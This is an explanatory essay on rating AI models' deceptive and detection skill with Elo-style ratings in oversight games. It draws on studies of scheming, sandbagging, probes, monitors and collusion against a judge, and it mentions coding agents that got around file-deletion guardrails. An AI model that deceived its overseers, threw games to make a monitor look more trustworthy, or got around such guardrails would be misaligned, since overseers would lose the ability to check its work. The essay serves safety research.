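# Measuring deceptive skill against opponents of different strength with Elo-style ratings

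## Why deception has no fixed difficulty

Deceptive skill, in an AI system, is the ability to get people or other AI systems to believe things that are false. Researchers want to measure it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model that could reliably fool the people who check its work could do damage that nobody would notice in time. One method uses Elo, the system that turns chess players' wins and losses into ratings. Two models play a game in which one tries to mislead and the other tries to catch it. After many such games, each model gets one rating as a deceiver and another as a detector. These ratings are more awkward to work with than an exam mark, but researchers use them because how hard a lie is to catch depends on who is trying to catch it.

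*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) reports data that show this with a single set of lies. The researchers ran a detective game for visitors at an Italian-language science festival for three days. Each visitor reads a short case file, for example about the theft of a university's banking passwords, and then asks two chat agents up to four questions each. Both agents run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and neither sees the other's conversation. One agent is told always to tell the truth, while the other may lie but doesn't have to. The visitor then picks an agent to shut off, and wins by picking the one that is allowed to lie.

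Visitors started 467 games and finished 415. They picked the right agent in 235 of the finished games, or 56.6%, where a coin toss would get 50%. Two cruder detectors did better on the same conversations. Always picking the agent with fewer words as the deceiver was right 60.8% of the time. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that weighs several features together, reached 75.6% (give or take 4.2 points) using only answer length, hedging phrases, question marks and ellipses. Question marks helped most. The deceptive agent turned a question back on the player about three times as often as the truthful one did.

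The comparison favoured the software, so it doesn't show that software is better than people at spotting lies. With 415 games, luck alone could move the visitors' score by nearly five points either way, which may explain the gap between them and the word-count rule. The gap between the visitors and the classifier is too large to be luck, but the classifier had learned from other games with the same model and the same three stories, in which the researchers had already marked the liar. The visitors used a shared computer and had no training. Candussio and colleagues also built the rule and the classifier after the games were played. A deceiver instructed to write long, confident answers and ask no questions in return would presumably have evaded both.

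The lies were still the same in all three cases. GPT-4.1's success rate was about 43% against festival visitors and about 24% against the classifier, and neither figure is a better measure than the other of how good the model is at deceiving.

A detector's success also depends on the deceiver, even when the secret is the same. *Did you lie?* (2026) compares several lie detectors for language models, using models that lie because a prompt tells them to and "model organisms", which researchers have deliberately trained to have some flaw. Every detector except the one that uses a second model as a judge did much worse on the trained liars. One of them, DYL, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 (the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers) when a prompt told the model to keep a particular secret, but did worse when the model had learned the secret through training instead.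 On the whole, the detectors did better against more capable models, though nobody had told the models to keep signs of lying out of the written reasoning that the judge read. Even so, this result suggests that lies don't necessarily get harder for every detector to catch as models become more capable.

If a model solves 40 problems out of a fixed set of 100 mathematics problems, it still solves 40 after a rival company releases a model that solves 90. This is an *absolute score*, because the difficulty of the tasks doesn't change when other systems improve. By contrast, if a model gets its lies past the best available detector 40% of the time and someone builds a better detector, its success rate drops even though the model hasn't changed. This is a *relative score*, which has meaning only with respect to the opponents used to measure it. An Elo rating is the standard example.

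The *deceiver* is the player that tries to mislead, and the *detector*, which can be a person, another model or a word-count rule, tries to catch it. An *oversight game* is a contest with set rules in which the two have opposed goals and one of them wins. Examples include the festival game and the party games Mafia and Werewolf, where a hidden minority lies to the other players.

### Scheming and the race with research

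The worry behind most of this work is scheming, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines as "AI systems covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". Misaligned goals are goals that differ from what the developers intended. A system pursues them covertly if it hides its real aims and abilities from the people overseeing it, perhaps by behaving well whenever it is likely to be observed. It pursues them strategically if it follows a plan with several steps rather than just acting on reflex.

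The guide for human annotators in *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of scheming in AI agents, defines scheming more narrowly, requiring a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses the word more loosely, applying it to coding agents that got around guardrails against deleting files, and destroyed important ones, to finish a job. By any of these definitions, the deceptive agent at the festival wasn't scheming, because its instructions allowed what it did. An oversight game tests whether a model can keep something hidden, but doesn't show whether the model has any goal of its own worth hiding.

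One plan for making more powerful AI systems safe is to have AI systems do much of the necessary research. The plan depends on when scheming becomes possible, which is why people care about the timing. Jan Leike set out a version in *Alignment MVP* in 2022, while he worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. He suggested building a system just trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to align its more capable successors. Such a system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster than they do and try far more ideas in parallel.

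The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how this idea might fail in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Human researchers are slow and scarce, and they may run out of time if AI starts to accelerate AI development. So it would be very good news if models could do research at the level of top human experts before they could scheme successfully. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the earliest such models won't be schemers, at least if they arrive soon and resemble the models of 2025, which he thought quite unlikely to be scheming. He adds that a research field can have a long-term aim even if some of the systems working in it only do narrow, short tasks and then stop.

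Carlsmith also describes the opposite view, which he calls "If science then scheming". On this view, any AI that can do science at the level of top humans must plan toward long-term goals and understand its own situation, and any such AI schemes by default. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models internally, gives a related argument. A system that can complete a months-long research project has to pursue intermediate goals, and some of those, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Hiding them from overseers is useful too. Carlsmith leaves the question open, but he points out that the pessimistic view implies strong predictions about how much science non-scheming models will be able to do.

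Whether a capable model would scheme is a separate question from whether it would get away with it. There is no fixed level of capability at which a model can deceive its overseers, because the level depends on who the overseers are. A model could easily fool a tired engineer skimming its code but fail against a second model that reads every line of its reasoning, backed by traps that look like safe chances to misbehave. The skill needed to do the research is the same under either kind of oversight. So with the same model, research could come before successful scheming at a company with the stronger oversight, and after it at a company that relies on the engineer.

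A 2025 forum post, *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be*, estimates the chance that scheming first appears at each level of model capability, for companies that take different amounts of care. It assumes that developers quickly stamp out any scheming they catch, so scheming will show up at about the level of capability where it works. For a model at the level of a professional researcher, the estimates are 10% at the more careful companies, 25% at one where at most a few dozen staff care about safety and lack wider support, and 50% where practically nobody cares. For a model as good as the best human, they are 10%, 30% and 70%. These numbers deserve little weight as forecasts, because they are "based on vibes", as the post says, and combine the chance that a model would scheme with the chance that it would succeed. But nobody could make these estimates without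 first specifying the overseers, which people usually leave out when they ask how hard deception is.

Leaving the detector out of a measure of deception has practical consequences, because companies write safety rules around capability thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), xAI's framework covers loss of control and bases its thresholds on scores from public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. This makes sense for a skill with a fixed difficulty, but a deception score could support a threshold only if the benchmark included a detector that fairly represented the one the company relies on. Some research does account for the overseer. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of negotiations between unequally capable language models, draws on work that treats the success of oversight as a function of the capability gap between the overseer and the system it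 oversees.

### Ability, tendency and success

Arguments about deceptive AI often go wrong because "this model is deceptive" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the model could mislead a competent opponent if it tried, that it often deceives when it has the chance, or that it has gotten lies past a particular detector.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes "capabilities", what systems can do to undermine control, from "propensities", how often and why they do it. Many recent benchmarks measure propensity. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software work from start to finish, models actively deceived in 49.9% of cases at baseline, in 55.6% when the prompt added a reward and in 68.5% when it added pressure. The prompts changed the models' incentives but presumably not their skill at deceiving. Not every model deceived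 more when offered a reward, and GLM-5.2's rate fell from 62.5% to 49.2%.

We also can't infer a model's tendency to deceive from its general strength. In *DecepEval* (2026), Claude models deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability when the set-up encouraged deception. In tool-use tasks, stronger models generally deceived less.

Another problem with counting deceptions is that a grader can count only the ones it recognises. A model that lied rarely but badly could therefore end up with a worse record than one that lied constantly but well. Games with assigned roles avoid this problem because the organisers know from the start who the deceiver is. However, these games don't measure a model's tendency to deceive, because the model is instructed to do so.

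The evidence that models deceive strategically without being told to is weaker than the headlines suggest. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the case for strategic deception "weakly plausible". Their main doubt was whether the models were pursuing goals or only matching patterns under artificial prompts. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability, and they say the systems they covered are a generation behind. A high Elo-style rating for deception wouldn't settle whether a model was pursuing a goal or matching patterns.

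Success at deception requires an opponent, arguably by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that "deceive", unlike "lie", is a success verb. A person can lie to someone who doesn't believe them, but on the traditional definition they deceive only if the target comes to hold a false belief. That definition also requires an intention to deceive, which is contentious for a language model. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) drops the intention requirement but keeps the target's false belief. On its definition, a system deceives when it regularly gives others false beliefs because doing so serves some end besides accuracy. This makes deception a matter of behaviour and leaves open whether the system has beliefs or goals of its own.

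A deceiver's win is only a rough sign that the player believed something false. A player who distrusts both agents and guesses will lose half the time without being deceived. The 43% success rate at the festival is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because the deceiver would have won about half the games if every visitor had tossed a coin.

Safety teams most want to know a model's ability to deceive, but nobody can observe that ability directly. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* reports that tests of simpler component skills were poor predictors of how models did in tests of scheming itself. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, recommends testing the capability of interest itself wherever possible. For deception, that means having the model try to fool someone, and the result is a success rate against that particular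 opponent.

This leaves two problems. The first is how to turn wins and losses against varied opponents into a rating of the deceiver that stays meaningful against new opponents. The second is how to compare that rating with a measure of research ability that doesn't change when detectors improve, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. Answering whether useful research will come before successful scheming requires solving both.

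## Turning wins and losses into ratings for deceivers and detectors

The Elo system gives each player one number and assumes that only the difference between two players' numbers affects who is likely to win. In an oversight game, that difference is the *rating gap*, meaning the deception rating minus the opposing detection rating. If the gap is G points, the deceiver's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−G/400))

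| Rating gap | Odds that the deceiver wins | Chance that the deceiver wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

With a negative gap the players swap places, so a deceiver 1,200 points below its detector wins 0.1% of the time.

The deceiver's odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, equal 10^(G/400), so every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Taking logarithms gives log10(odds) = G/400, so the rating gap is the log odds of winning in different units. An extra 200 points therefore raises the deceiver's chance of winning much more in an even contest than in a lopsided one. Going from a gap of 0 to a gap of 200 adds 26 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 1,200 adds about 0.2.

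The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions. In chess, the formula gives an expected score because a draw counts as half a win. Every oversight game has a winner, so here the formula gives the probability of a win.

### Where the formula came from

The formula is older than Elo's system. Ralph Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who seems to have proposed it first, for chess, in 1929. Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it again in 1952. Bradley had become interested in taste tests, where judges can say which of two samples they prefer but have no scale for measuring flavour. In one of their examples, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive "worth", and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its worth divided by the sum of the two worths. If we define an item's rating as 400 times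 the base-10 logarithm of its worth, we get exactly the Elo formula.

Arpad Elo, a physicist, began developing his rating system in 1959 as chairman of a US Chess Federation committee. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), he describes it as a way to convert rating differences into winning probabilities and back, and says it works for any activity in which two individuals or teams compete against each other.

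The Danish statistician Georg Rasch used the same mathematics for intelligence tests. *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (Rasch, 1961) pairs a person with a test item instead of another person. The odds of a correct answer are the person's ability multiplied by the item's easiness. Rasch showed that we can estimate how hard the items are without knowing how able the people are, and vice versa.

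Oversight games are more like Rasch's tests than like chess, because deceivers play only against detectors, just as test-takers are matched only against test items and not against each other.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews many other ways to derive the formula. It also proposes a measure of model simplicity and shows that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry is the simplest model for paired comparisons. This makes it a sensible default, though results from deception games may not fit it.

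### A worked example

Suppose that deceivers A and B each play many games against detectors X and Y, and that the deceivers win this often:

| | Against X | Against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver A | 75% | 50% |
| Deceiver B | 50% | 25% |

The starting point is arbitrary, so let X's rating be 0. B wins half its games against X, so B's rating is 0 too. A wins 75% of its games against X, which is odds of 3 to 1, so A's rating is 400 × log10(3), or about 191. A wins half its games against Y, so Y's rating is also about 191.

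We used only three of the win rates to calculate all four ratings, so we can test the model on the win rate we left out, B's against Y. B is rated 191 points below Y, so the formula predicts that B wins 25% of the time, which matches the table.

If B had beaten Y half the time, no set of four ratings would reproduce all four win rates. The best fit would give A about 69% against X and 56% against Y, and B about 56% against X and 44% against Y, so every prediction would be off by about six and a half percentage points. A standard statistical test would reject the model with 100 games per pair, but would fall just short of rejecting it with 50.

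Bradley describes the general version of this test, which compares the ratings with a looser model where every deceiver-detector pair has its own win rate. Larger grids allow a much stricter test. With 14 models in each role, there are 196 win rates but only 28 ratings, and 27 of those are free to vary because we set one by hand.

The example also shows why a model needs two ratings. Suppose that one language model plays as both A and X, and a second plays as both B and Y. The first is 191 points better at deceiving and the second is 191 points better at detecting, but a single chess-style rating would put them level, because each fools the other half the time. A chess player does much the same thing with either colour, but deceiving and detecting are different tasks, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

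*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives each language model two ratings in each of four oversight games. One rates the model as the deceiver, called "Houdini", and the other as the detector, called "Guard".

### Updating after each game, or fitting all the games at once

Real win rates are noisy and rarely fit together as neatly as these. Researchers use two methods to get ratings from them. One is the method familiar from chess, which changes a player's rating after every game:

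R' = R + K(S − E)

R is the old rating and R' is the new one. S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the chance of winning that the formula predicted before the game. K sets how far one result can move a rating. A player that does better than expected gains points, and an unexpected win adds more points than an expected one.

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses this method for a text version of the party game of the same name, in which two hidden impostors try to kill five crewmates without getting caught. Every model starts at 1500, and K is 32. The paper rates each impostor against the average of the crewmates' ratings. An impostor at 1500 that beats crewmates who average 1500 gains 16 points, because its expected score was 0.5. If the crewmates average 1700, the same win is worth about 24 points. The formula has no term for the other impostor, so a model can gain points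 because its partner played well, although random assignment should even this out over many games.

Ratings from this method depend on the order of the games, since each update starts from the ratings at that moment. Suppose a deceiver starts at 1500 and plays 20 games against a detector whose rating we hold at 1500. The deceiver finishes at about 1452 if it wins the first ten games and loses the last ten, but at about 1548 if it loses the first ten and wins the last ten. The ratings differ by almost 100 points even though the record is ten wins and ten losses in both cases.

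This is acceptable in chess because people improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. But a language model that isn't updated is just as skilled after ten losses as before, so giving its latest games more weight only adds noise. With K at 32, the rating never settles, however many games the model plays. Against an evenly matched opponent of fixed strength, it keeps varying around the right value with a standard deviation of about 50 points. A smaller K reduces this variation but makes the rating slower to approach the right value. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* gives K values of 10, 15 and 25 for chess.

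The other method is to fit every rating at once after all the games are over. Engels and colleagues have every Guard play every Houdini and record the share of games the Guard wins. They then use maximum likelihood, which finds the ratings that make those results most probable. A computer starts with guessed ratings, calculates the win rate they imply for every pair, and adjusts them until no change improves the fit. At the best fit, each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

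The order of the games doesn't affect a batch fit. Bradley shows that, for a given schedule, each player's total number of wins contains all the information about the ratings. A deceiver with ten wins and ten losses against the same detector gets the same rating whether the wins or the losses came first.

The update K(S − E) moves the ratings a small step in the direction that makes the latest result more probable. A batch fit takes the same kind of step for all the games together, and repeats it until no change in the ratings would make the results more probable. For models that don't change during the experiment, the batch fit is the better choice.

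With either method, a chain of games has to link every player to every other, though not every pair has to meet. If A plays only X and B plays only Y, their results can't show whether A or B is the better deceiver, because X could be much weaker than Y.

Both studies use the bootstrap to show how much of a rating could be luck. They draw games at random from the ones the models played until they have a new set of the same size, in which the same game can be drawn more than once, and then recalculate the ratings. Engels and colleagues do this 200 times, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso do it 1,000 times. The range that contains 90% or 95% of the results serves as an interval around the rating. If each new set puts the *Among Us* games in random order, averaging the ratings across sets should also remove much of the effect of order.

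These intervals account only for chance variation in the game results. They would be just as narrow if Elo were the wrong formula or if the rules favoured one side.

### The arbitrary constant and the bias of the rules

In the worked example we set X to 0, but we could have set it to 1,000, which would put A and Y at 1,191 and B at 1,000. The gaps between ratings would stay the same, and so would the predictions. Elo makes a related point by comparing ratings with temperature. The rating scale has no fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water, which set the Celsius scale. A deception rating of 1,500 from one study therefore isn't comparable with a 1,500 from another.

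Shifting the ratings leaves the predicted results unchanged only if we add the same constant to every rating. If we added 100 points only to the deceivers, a deceiver with an even chance against a detector would instead be predicted to win 64% of the time. The game results therefore determine the gap between the two roles' ratings. But that gap depends on the rules as well as on skill, because the rules can make one role easier than the other.

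A simplified game of Mafia shows how large this effect can be. One mafioso hides among five villagers. Each day the players eliminate one player, each night the mafioso kills a villager, and the mafioso wins if only one villager is left. Suppose the game opens with a day and the players choose whom to eliminate at random, so skill plays no part. The mafioso wins 62.5% of the time with five villagers, but only about 46% of the time with six. In Elo terms, the extra villager moves the gap by about 119 points in the detectors' favour, even though no player has become better at lying or spotting lies.

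It can also be hard to predict which side a rule will help. If the game opens with a night instead, adding a sixth villager raises the mafioso's chance of winning from about 53% to 62.5%, because the extra player changes how many people are alive at each vote and can leave the villagers without a final vote they would otherwise have had. *Among Us* has similar settings. For example, the impostors win if the game reaches 50 steps, so a shorter time limit would presumably raise every deception rating relative to the detection ratings.

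In the worked example, one model plays as both A and X. Its deception rating is 191 and its detection rating is 0, so it looks like a much better deceiver than detector. Suppose a rule change divides every deceiver's odds of winning by three. A now beats X 50% of the time and Y 25% of the time, while B beats X 25% of the time and Y 10% of the time. If we keep X at 0, Y stays at 191, A falls to 0 and B falls to −191. The model now looks equally good at deceiving and detecting, even though A is still 191 points above B and Y is still 191 points above X.

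Comparisons within a role can therefore stay valid when the rules change, at least if the change affects all the players equally, but comparisons between roles don't. If a model's deception rating exceeds its detection rating by 100 points, the model would fool a copy of itself 64% of the time in this game under these rules. It doesn't follow that the model is better at deceiving than at detecting in general.

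Analysts can measure and remove the bias in the rules of chess, which favour White by giving it the first move. The same players take both colours under a single rating, so any extra success with White must come from the colour. Bradley describes the equivalent for taste tests, in which judges may favour whichever sample they try first. The model adds a constant to the log odds, and experimenters can estimate this constant by serving the samples in both orders.

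This doesn't work when each role has its own rating. If a model plays both roles and wins more often as a deceiver, the rules may favor deceivers or the model may be better at deceiving, and we can't tell which from the games. We could separate the two by assuming that models are on average equally skilled in both roles, but people want to use the ratings to find out whether that is true.

A rule change may also affect some players more than others. Engels and colleagues ran Mafia only with five villagers and one mafioso, and they warn that other set-ups could change how the ratings grow with a model's general ability.

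### Why near-certain outcomes are hard to measure

Lopsided contests often matter most for safety. A company may accept a monitor that catches a model 99.9% of the time but not one that catches it 95% of the time, especially if the model will have many chances to deceive it.

It takes thousands of games to tell very low success rates apart. A deceiver with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of winning none of its first 1,000 games. If a deceiver never wins, we need about 3,000 games before we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 0.1%. Estimating the rate takes more games than putting an upper limit on it. Fifty games between evenly matched players are enough to estimate the rating gap to within about 100 points, but for a deceiver that wins 0.1% of the time, the same precision takes about 12,500 games.

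Engels and colleagues ran one of their four games, a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from its developer, 50 times for each pair of models. Fifty runs is a reasonable number when either side could win. But a deceiver that loses all 50 could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, so the result is consistent with a rating 500, 1,200 or 3,000 points below its opponent's.

If a deceiver loses every game against every detector, a batch fit has no best rating for it, because a lower rating always fits slightly better. The software eventually stops searching, at a number that depends on its settings. Bradley discusses the equivalent problem for taste tests and says that it doesn't usually come up in practice, but a test of a strong monitor against weak deceivers could easily produce it. A bootstrap interval would show no uncertainty in the deceiver's rating, even though this is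 the case with the most uncertainty, because resampling from 50 losses always gives 50 losses.

Updating after each game always gives a finite rating, but the rating may be inaccurate. With K at 32, a deceiver that starts level with a fixed detector and loses its first 50 games drops by only about 365 points, so the formula still gives it an 11% chance of winning the next one.

Comparing a weak deceiver with a strong detector through opponents of intermediate strength takes fewer games than matching them directly. Suppose that deceiver C beats a weak detector, V, in one game out of eleven. A stronger deceiver, D, beats V in ten games out of eleven but beats a strong detector, W, in only one out of eleven. Each of these results corresponds to a gap of 400 points. Together they place C 1,200 points below W, so the formula gives C a 0.1% chance of fooling W. A few hundred games, none of them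 between C and W, would be enough to estimate the three win rates reasonably well.

The 0.1% then depends on the formula being right far from where anyone has tested it. Elo originally used a different curve, based on the normal distribution. According to Plus' *Sports page deciding who's top*, the two curves are nearly the same except in the tails. Bradley found that models based on them give very similar results in applications, so ordinary game results don't help much in choosing between them. But from the same three win rates, the usual formula gives C about one chance in 1,000 of fooling W, while the normal curve gives it about one in 32,000.

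## What the two ratings measure besides lying and spotting lies

Even when the Elo formula fits every result, a rating records only how often a player wins. Players can win or lose for reasons that have little to do with lying or spotting lies. A deceiver may need to write working code or plan several moves ahead to win. A detector may win because the organisers gave it more evidence than its rivals, or because it accuses everyone.

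### Winning without lying better

In one of the four games that Engels and colleagues ran, the deceiver has to add a hidden fault to a computer program. It wins only if the program still passes its ordinary tests, the fault works, and the detector doesn't flag the program. More capable models won this game more often, which raised their deception ratings, because they more often produced working code. When the code worked, a stronger model's fault was no more likely to escape notice than a weaker model's.

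A model's rating can rise because it writes working code more often, even if it is no better at hiding faults. Suppose a model produces working code 30% of the time and the detector misses half of the working faults, so the model wins 15% of its games. Its successor produces working code 60% of the time and the detector still misses half, so the successor wins 30%. Under the Elo formula, that is a gain of 154 points.

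Capable models may still hide faults better than weak ones, despite this finding. Weak models may produce working code mainly for the easier programs, so the detectors may have faced different kinds of cases from weak and strong models. But the rise in the ratings isn't evidence of better concealment. A company worried about sabotage cares about the combined success rate, since a fault that doesn't work does no harm, but someone studying how deceptive skill grows needs the two rates separately.

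In the role-played escape game, a third model narrates and decides whether the AI got away, so a deceiver wins by proposing plans that convince the narrator. Engels and colleagues point out that an AI that can describe a clever escape may not be able to carry one out.

Games built on conversation also reward skills other than lying and spotting lies. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*, 100 in each of 11 set-ups, with Meta's Llama 3.2 as every player. Google's Gemini then sorted the deceptive statements by type. Equivocation, meaning vague remarks that mislead without being false, made up 91.2% of them, and outright falsehoods made up 2.2%. An equivocating impostor might admit to having been near the storage room but claim not to have seen much.

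The impostors won most of the games, but the type of deception they used had no measurable link to the result. Extra impostors sharply lowered the crew's chances, and crews that ejected more players won more often. Part of this follows from the rules, because the crew can win by ejecting every impostor. The same model played every seat, so the games don't test whether a more skilful liar would have won more.

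In the *Among Us* games that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso analysed, 77% of the actions were something other than speaking. Some of these were deceptive, such as pretending to do a task, but others were plain tactics, such as choosing when to kill. Crewmates can also win without catching anyone, by finishing their tasks, so a model that works through its tasks efficiently will get a higher detection rating.

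### Scoring statements instead of games

One way around this is to score what the players say rather than who wins. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, do this for Werewolf games with eight players: four villagers, two werewolves, a seer who secretly learns one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect one player each night. After every public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive. The other players record whether they believed it and give it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Each player's suspicion of another carries over from one statement to the next:

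new suspicion = 0.7 × score for the latest statement + 0.3 × old suspicion

A player whose suspicion stood at 0.2, and who scores the next statement at 0.9, moves to 0.69.

This method measures how often speakers deceive and how often listeners notice, regardless of who wins. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, but it is unclear from that number alone whether they won because they lied well or because the villagers voted badly.

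The method's weakness is that it treats speakers' labels of their own statements as the truth. Villagers have no secret role to protect, yet they labelled 107 of their 150 statements (71%) as deceptive, compared with 56 of 74 (76%) for werewolves. The labels cover leaving out relevant information as well as lying, and many of the villagers' "deceptions" were just hedging or caution. Detecting these would not help a listener find a werewolf. Speakers could also mislabel their own statements. The paper's figures also conflict. Its summary gives 7,320 statements, with werewolves deceiving in 31% of their turns, while its results section gives 324 statements, most of which the speakers labelled deceptive.

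Researchers can avoid relying on the speaker by labelling statements according to role, so that everything a wolf says counts as deceptive. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is risky, because a classifier trained on such labels may detect differences between roles rather than lies. The paper analyses 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Each game has four wolves, four ordinary villagers and four good players with special powers. A simple text classifier distinguished the wolves' statements from the good side's with 85.7% accuracy. The same kind of classifier distinguished the special good players from the ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although both groups are on the honest side.

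This is because different roles have different things to talk about. A seer, for example, reports on inspections, and an ordinary villager has none to report. Cui and colleagues call this a "role-topic confound", because a classifier that seems to detect lying may only be detecting what each role usually talks about. The 89.8% is also the more impressive result, because guessing would be less accurate on that task. Always guessing "good side" would be right for about two-thirds of all the statements, but the special players and the villagers produced almost equal numbers of statements, so always guessing one of those groups would be right only about half the time.

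To reduce the problem, they compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, and found much subtler differences. Wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and slightly more expressing uncertainty. Wolves also seemed to use more emotional language, but this difference came almost entirely from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), and disappeared when the researchers removed that word from their list. Five language models that judged single statements picked the right side between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

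Even these results are about telling wolves from villagers, because nobody checked whether any statement was true. Wolves know who their teammates are and villagers don't, which affects what each says. A detector could earn a high rating in Werewolf by learning how each role tends to talk, but that skill would be of little use to a company checking an AI system's work.

### Refusing to play and losing on purpose

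A rating also assumes that both players are trying to win. Engels and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Haiku out of the escape game because it refused to play. If they had counted its refusals as losses, it would have received the same rating as a model that tried to deceive and failed every time. Leaving it out avoids that mistake but provides no estimate of how well it could deceive if it were willing.

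Occasional refusals are harder to notice. Suppose a model plays evenly matched opponents, refuses a fifth of its games and wins half of the rest. If refusals counted as losses, it would win 40% of its games and be rated 70 points below an equally skilled model that always plays.

Willingness to deceive can vary a lot between models and between prompts. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which four models each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth more to a player who doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is deadly. Only one player knows which room is deadly. Nobody tells that player to deceive the others, and it can get the top score without doing so. Over 49 games each, eight leading models deceived in anywhere from 6% of games (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 100% (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6).

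These differences probably have little to do with skill, because the researchers counted keeping quiet about the deadly room as deception, and any model can keep quiet. When they told all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. In oversight games, the deceiver is told to deceive, which should make models more alike in how readily they do it. But a deception rating still describes a model under one prompt, and a different prompt could make the model try harder.

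More worryingly, a model might play the game but lose on purpose. Researchers call deliberate underperformance in a test *sandbagging*. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers built models that sandbag, and other work which found that language models can often detect when they are being tested. Neither line of work shows that a model has ever lost an oversight game on purpose. But doing so would help a model hide how well it can deceive, and a better deceiver would presumably be better at making its losses look genuine.

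A high deception rating is stronger evidence about a model's skill than a low one. A model can't fool a strong detector in game after game unless it has the skill to win that game. But a low rating could mean that the model can't deceive, refuses to, or is deliberately playing below its ability. It's safest to treat the rating as a lower limit on the model's skill.

Deliberate losing can distort other players' ratings too. If a deceiver cuts its odds of winning by the same factor against every detector, only its own rating falls. But if it throws games against just one detector, such as the monitor its developer plans to use, that detector's rating also rises, and the developer may trust the monitor too much. Detectors can also throw games, for example to protect copies of themselves. Engels and colleagues warn that in the debate game, where two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge,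 advanced models might work together to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's errors.

### What detectors can see and what they are told to look for

Some detectors have access to evidence that others don't. A *probe* is a small classifier that looks at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on the activations of Microsoft's Phi-4, using examples of honesty and dishonesty from outside *Among Us*, and then tested them on the game. The probes reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 94% for lying and 99% for deception more broadly. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

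The listeners in *WOLF*, who could see only the conversation, did far worse, with suspicion scores that had an AUROC of between 55% and 58%. The two methods can't be compared fairly, though, because the games, the models and the definitions of deception all differed. The deception labels in *Among Us* also closely matched which players were impostors. Each player's private instructions state its role, so the probes may partly have detected that the model had been told it was the impostor.

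A fairer comparison found a much smaller advantage. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested detectors on AI agents that were secretly working on a second task besides the user's. Their best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read the agents' actions as text. They left some commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, out of one comparison because those models blocked too many requests, so refusals are a problem for detectors too.

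Probes have a clearer advantage when the text contains no sign of deception. The same researchers took two models that denied having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. A monitor that saw only the denials would have had to guess, however capable it was. A small classifier with access to activations could therefore get a higher detection rating than a far more capable model that reads the conversation.

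Instructions also affect how well a judge does. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked language models to judge whether an AI assistant had given a customer somebody else's private data. In the hardest cases, the other person's data looked just like the customer's own, so nothing in the conversation could reveal the leak. As expected, the models' balanced accuracy was 50.5%. It was 50.4% when Xu told them to imagine what the assistant would have answered in a second run and compare the two answers. It rose only to 68.2% when Xu gave them the customer's true record but didn't tell them what to do with it. With both the true record and a rule for comparing it with the answer, all six models tested scored 100%.

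Xu also gives a formula for the best score that any detector can get from the conversation alone:

highest balanced accuracy = 1/2 + D/2

D is the total variation distance, which measures how much the conversations with leaks differ from those without. It is 0 if every conversation is equally likely in both cases, and 1 if no conversation could occur in both. Suppose one leak in five is obvious, say because the assistant states a blood type when the customer asked for an address, and the rest look normal. Then D is 0.2, and no detector can be right more than 60% of the time.

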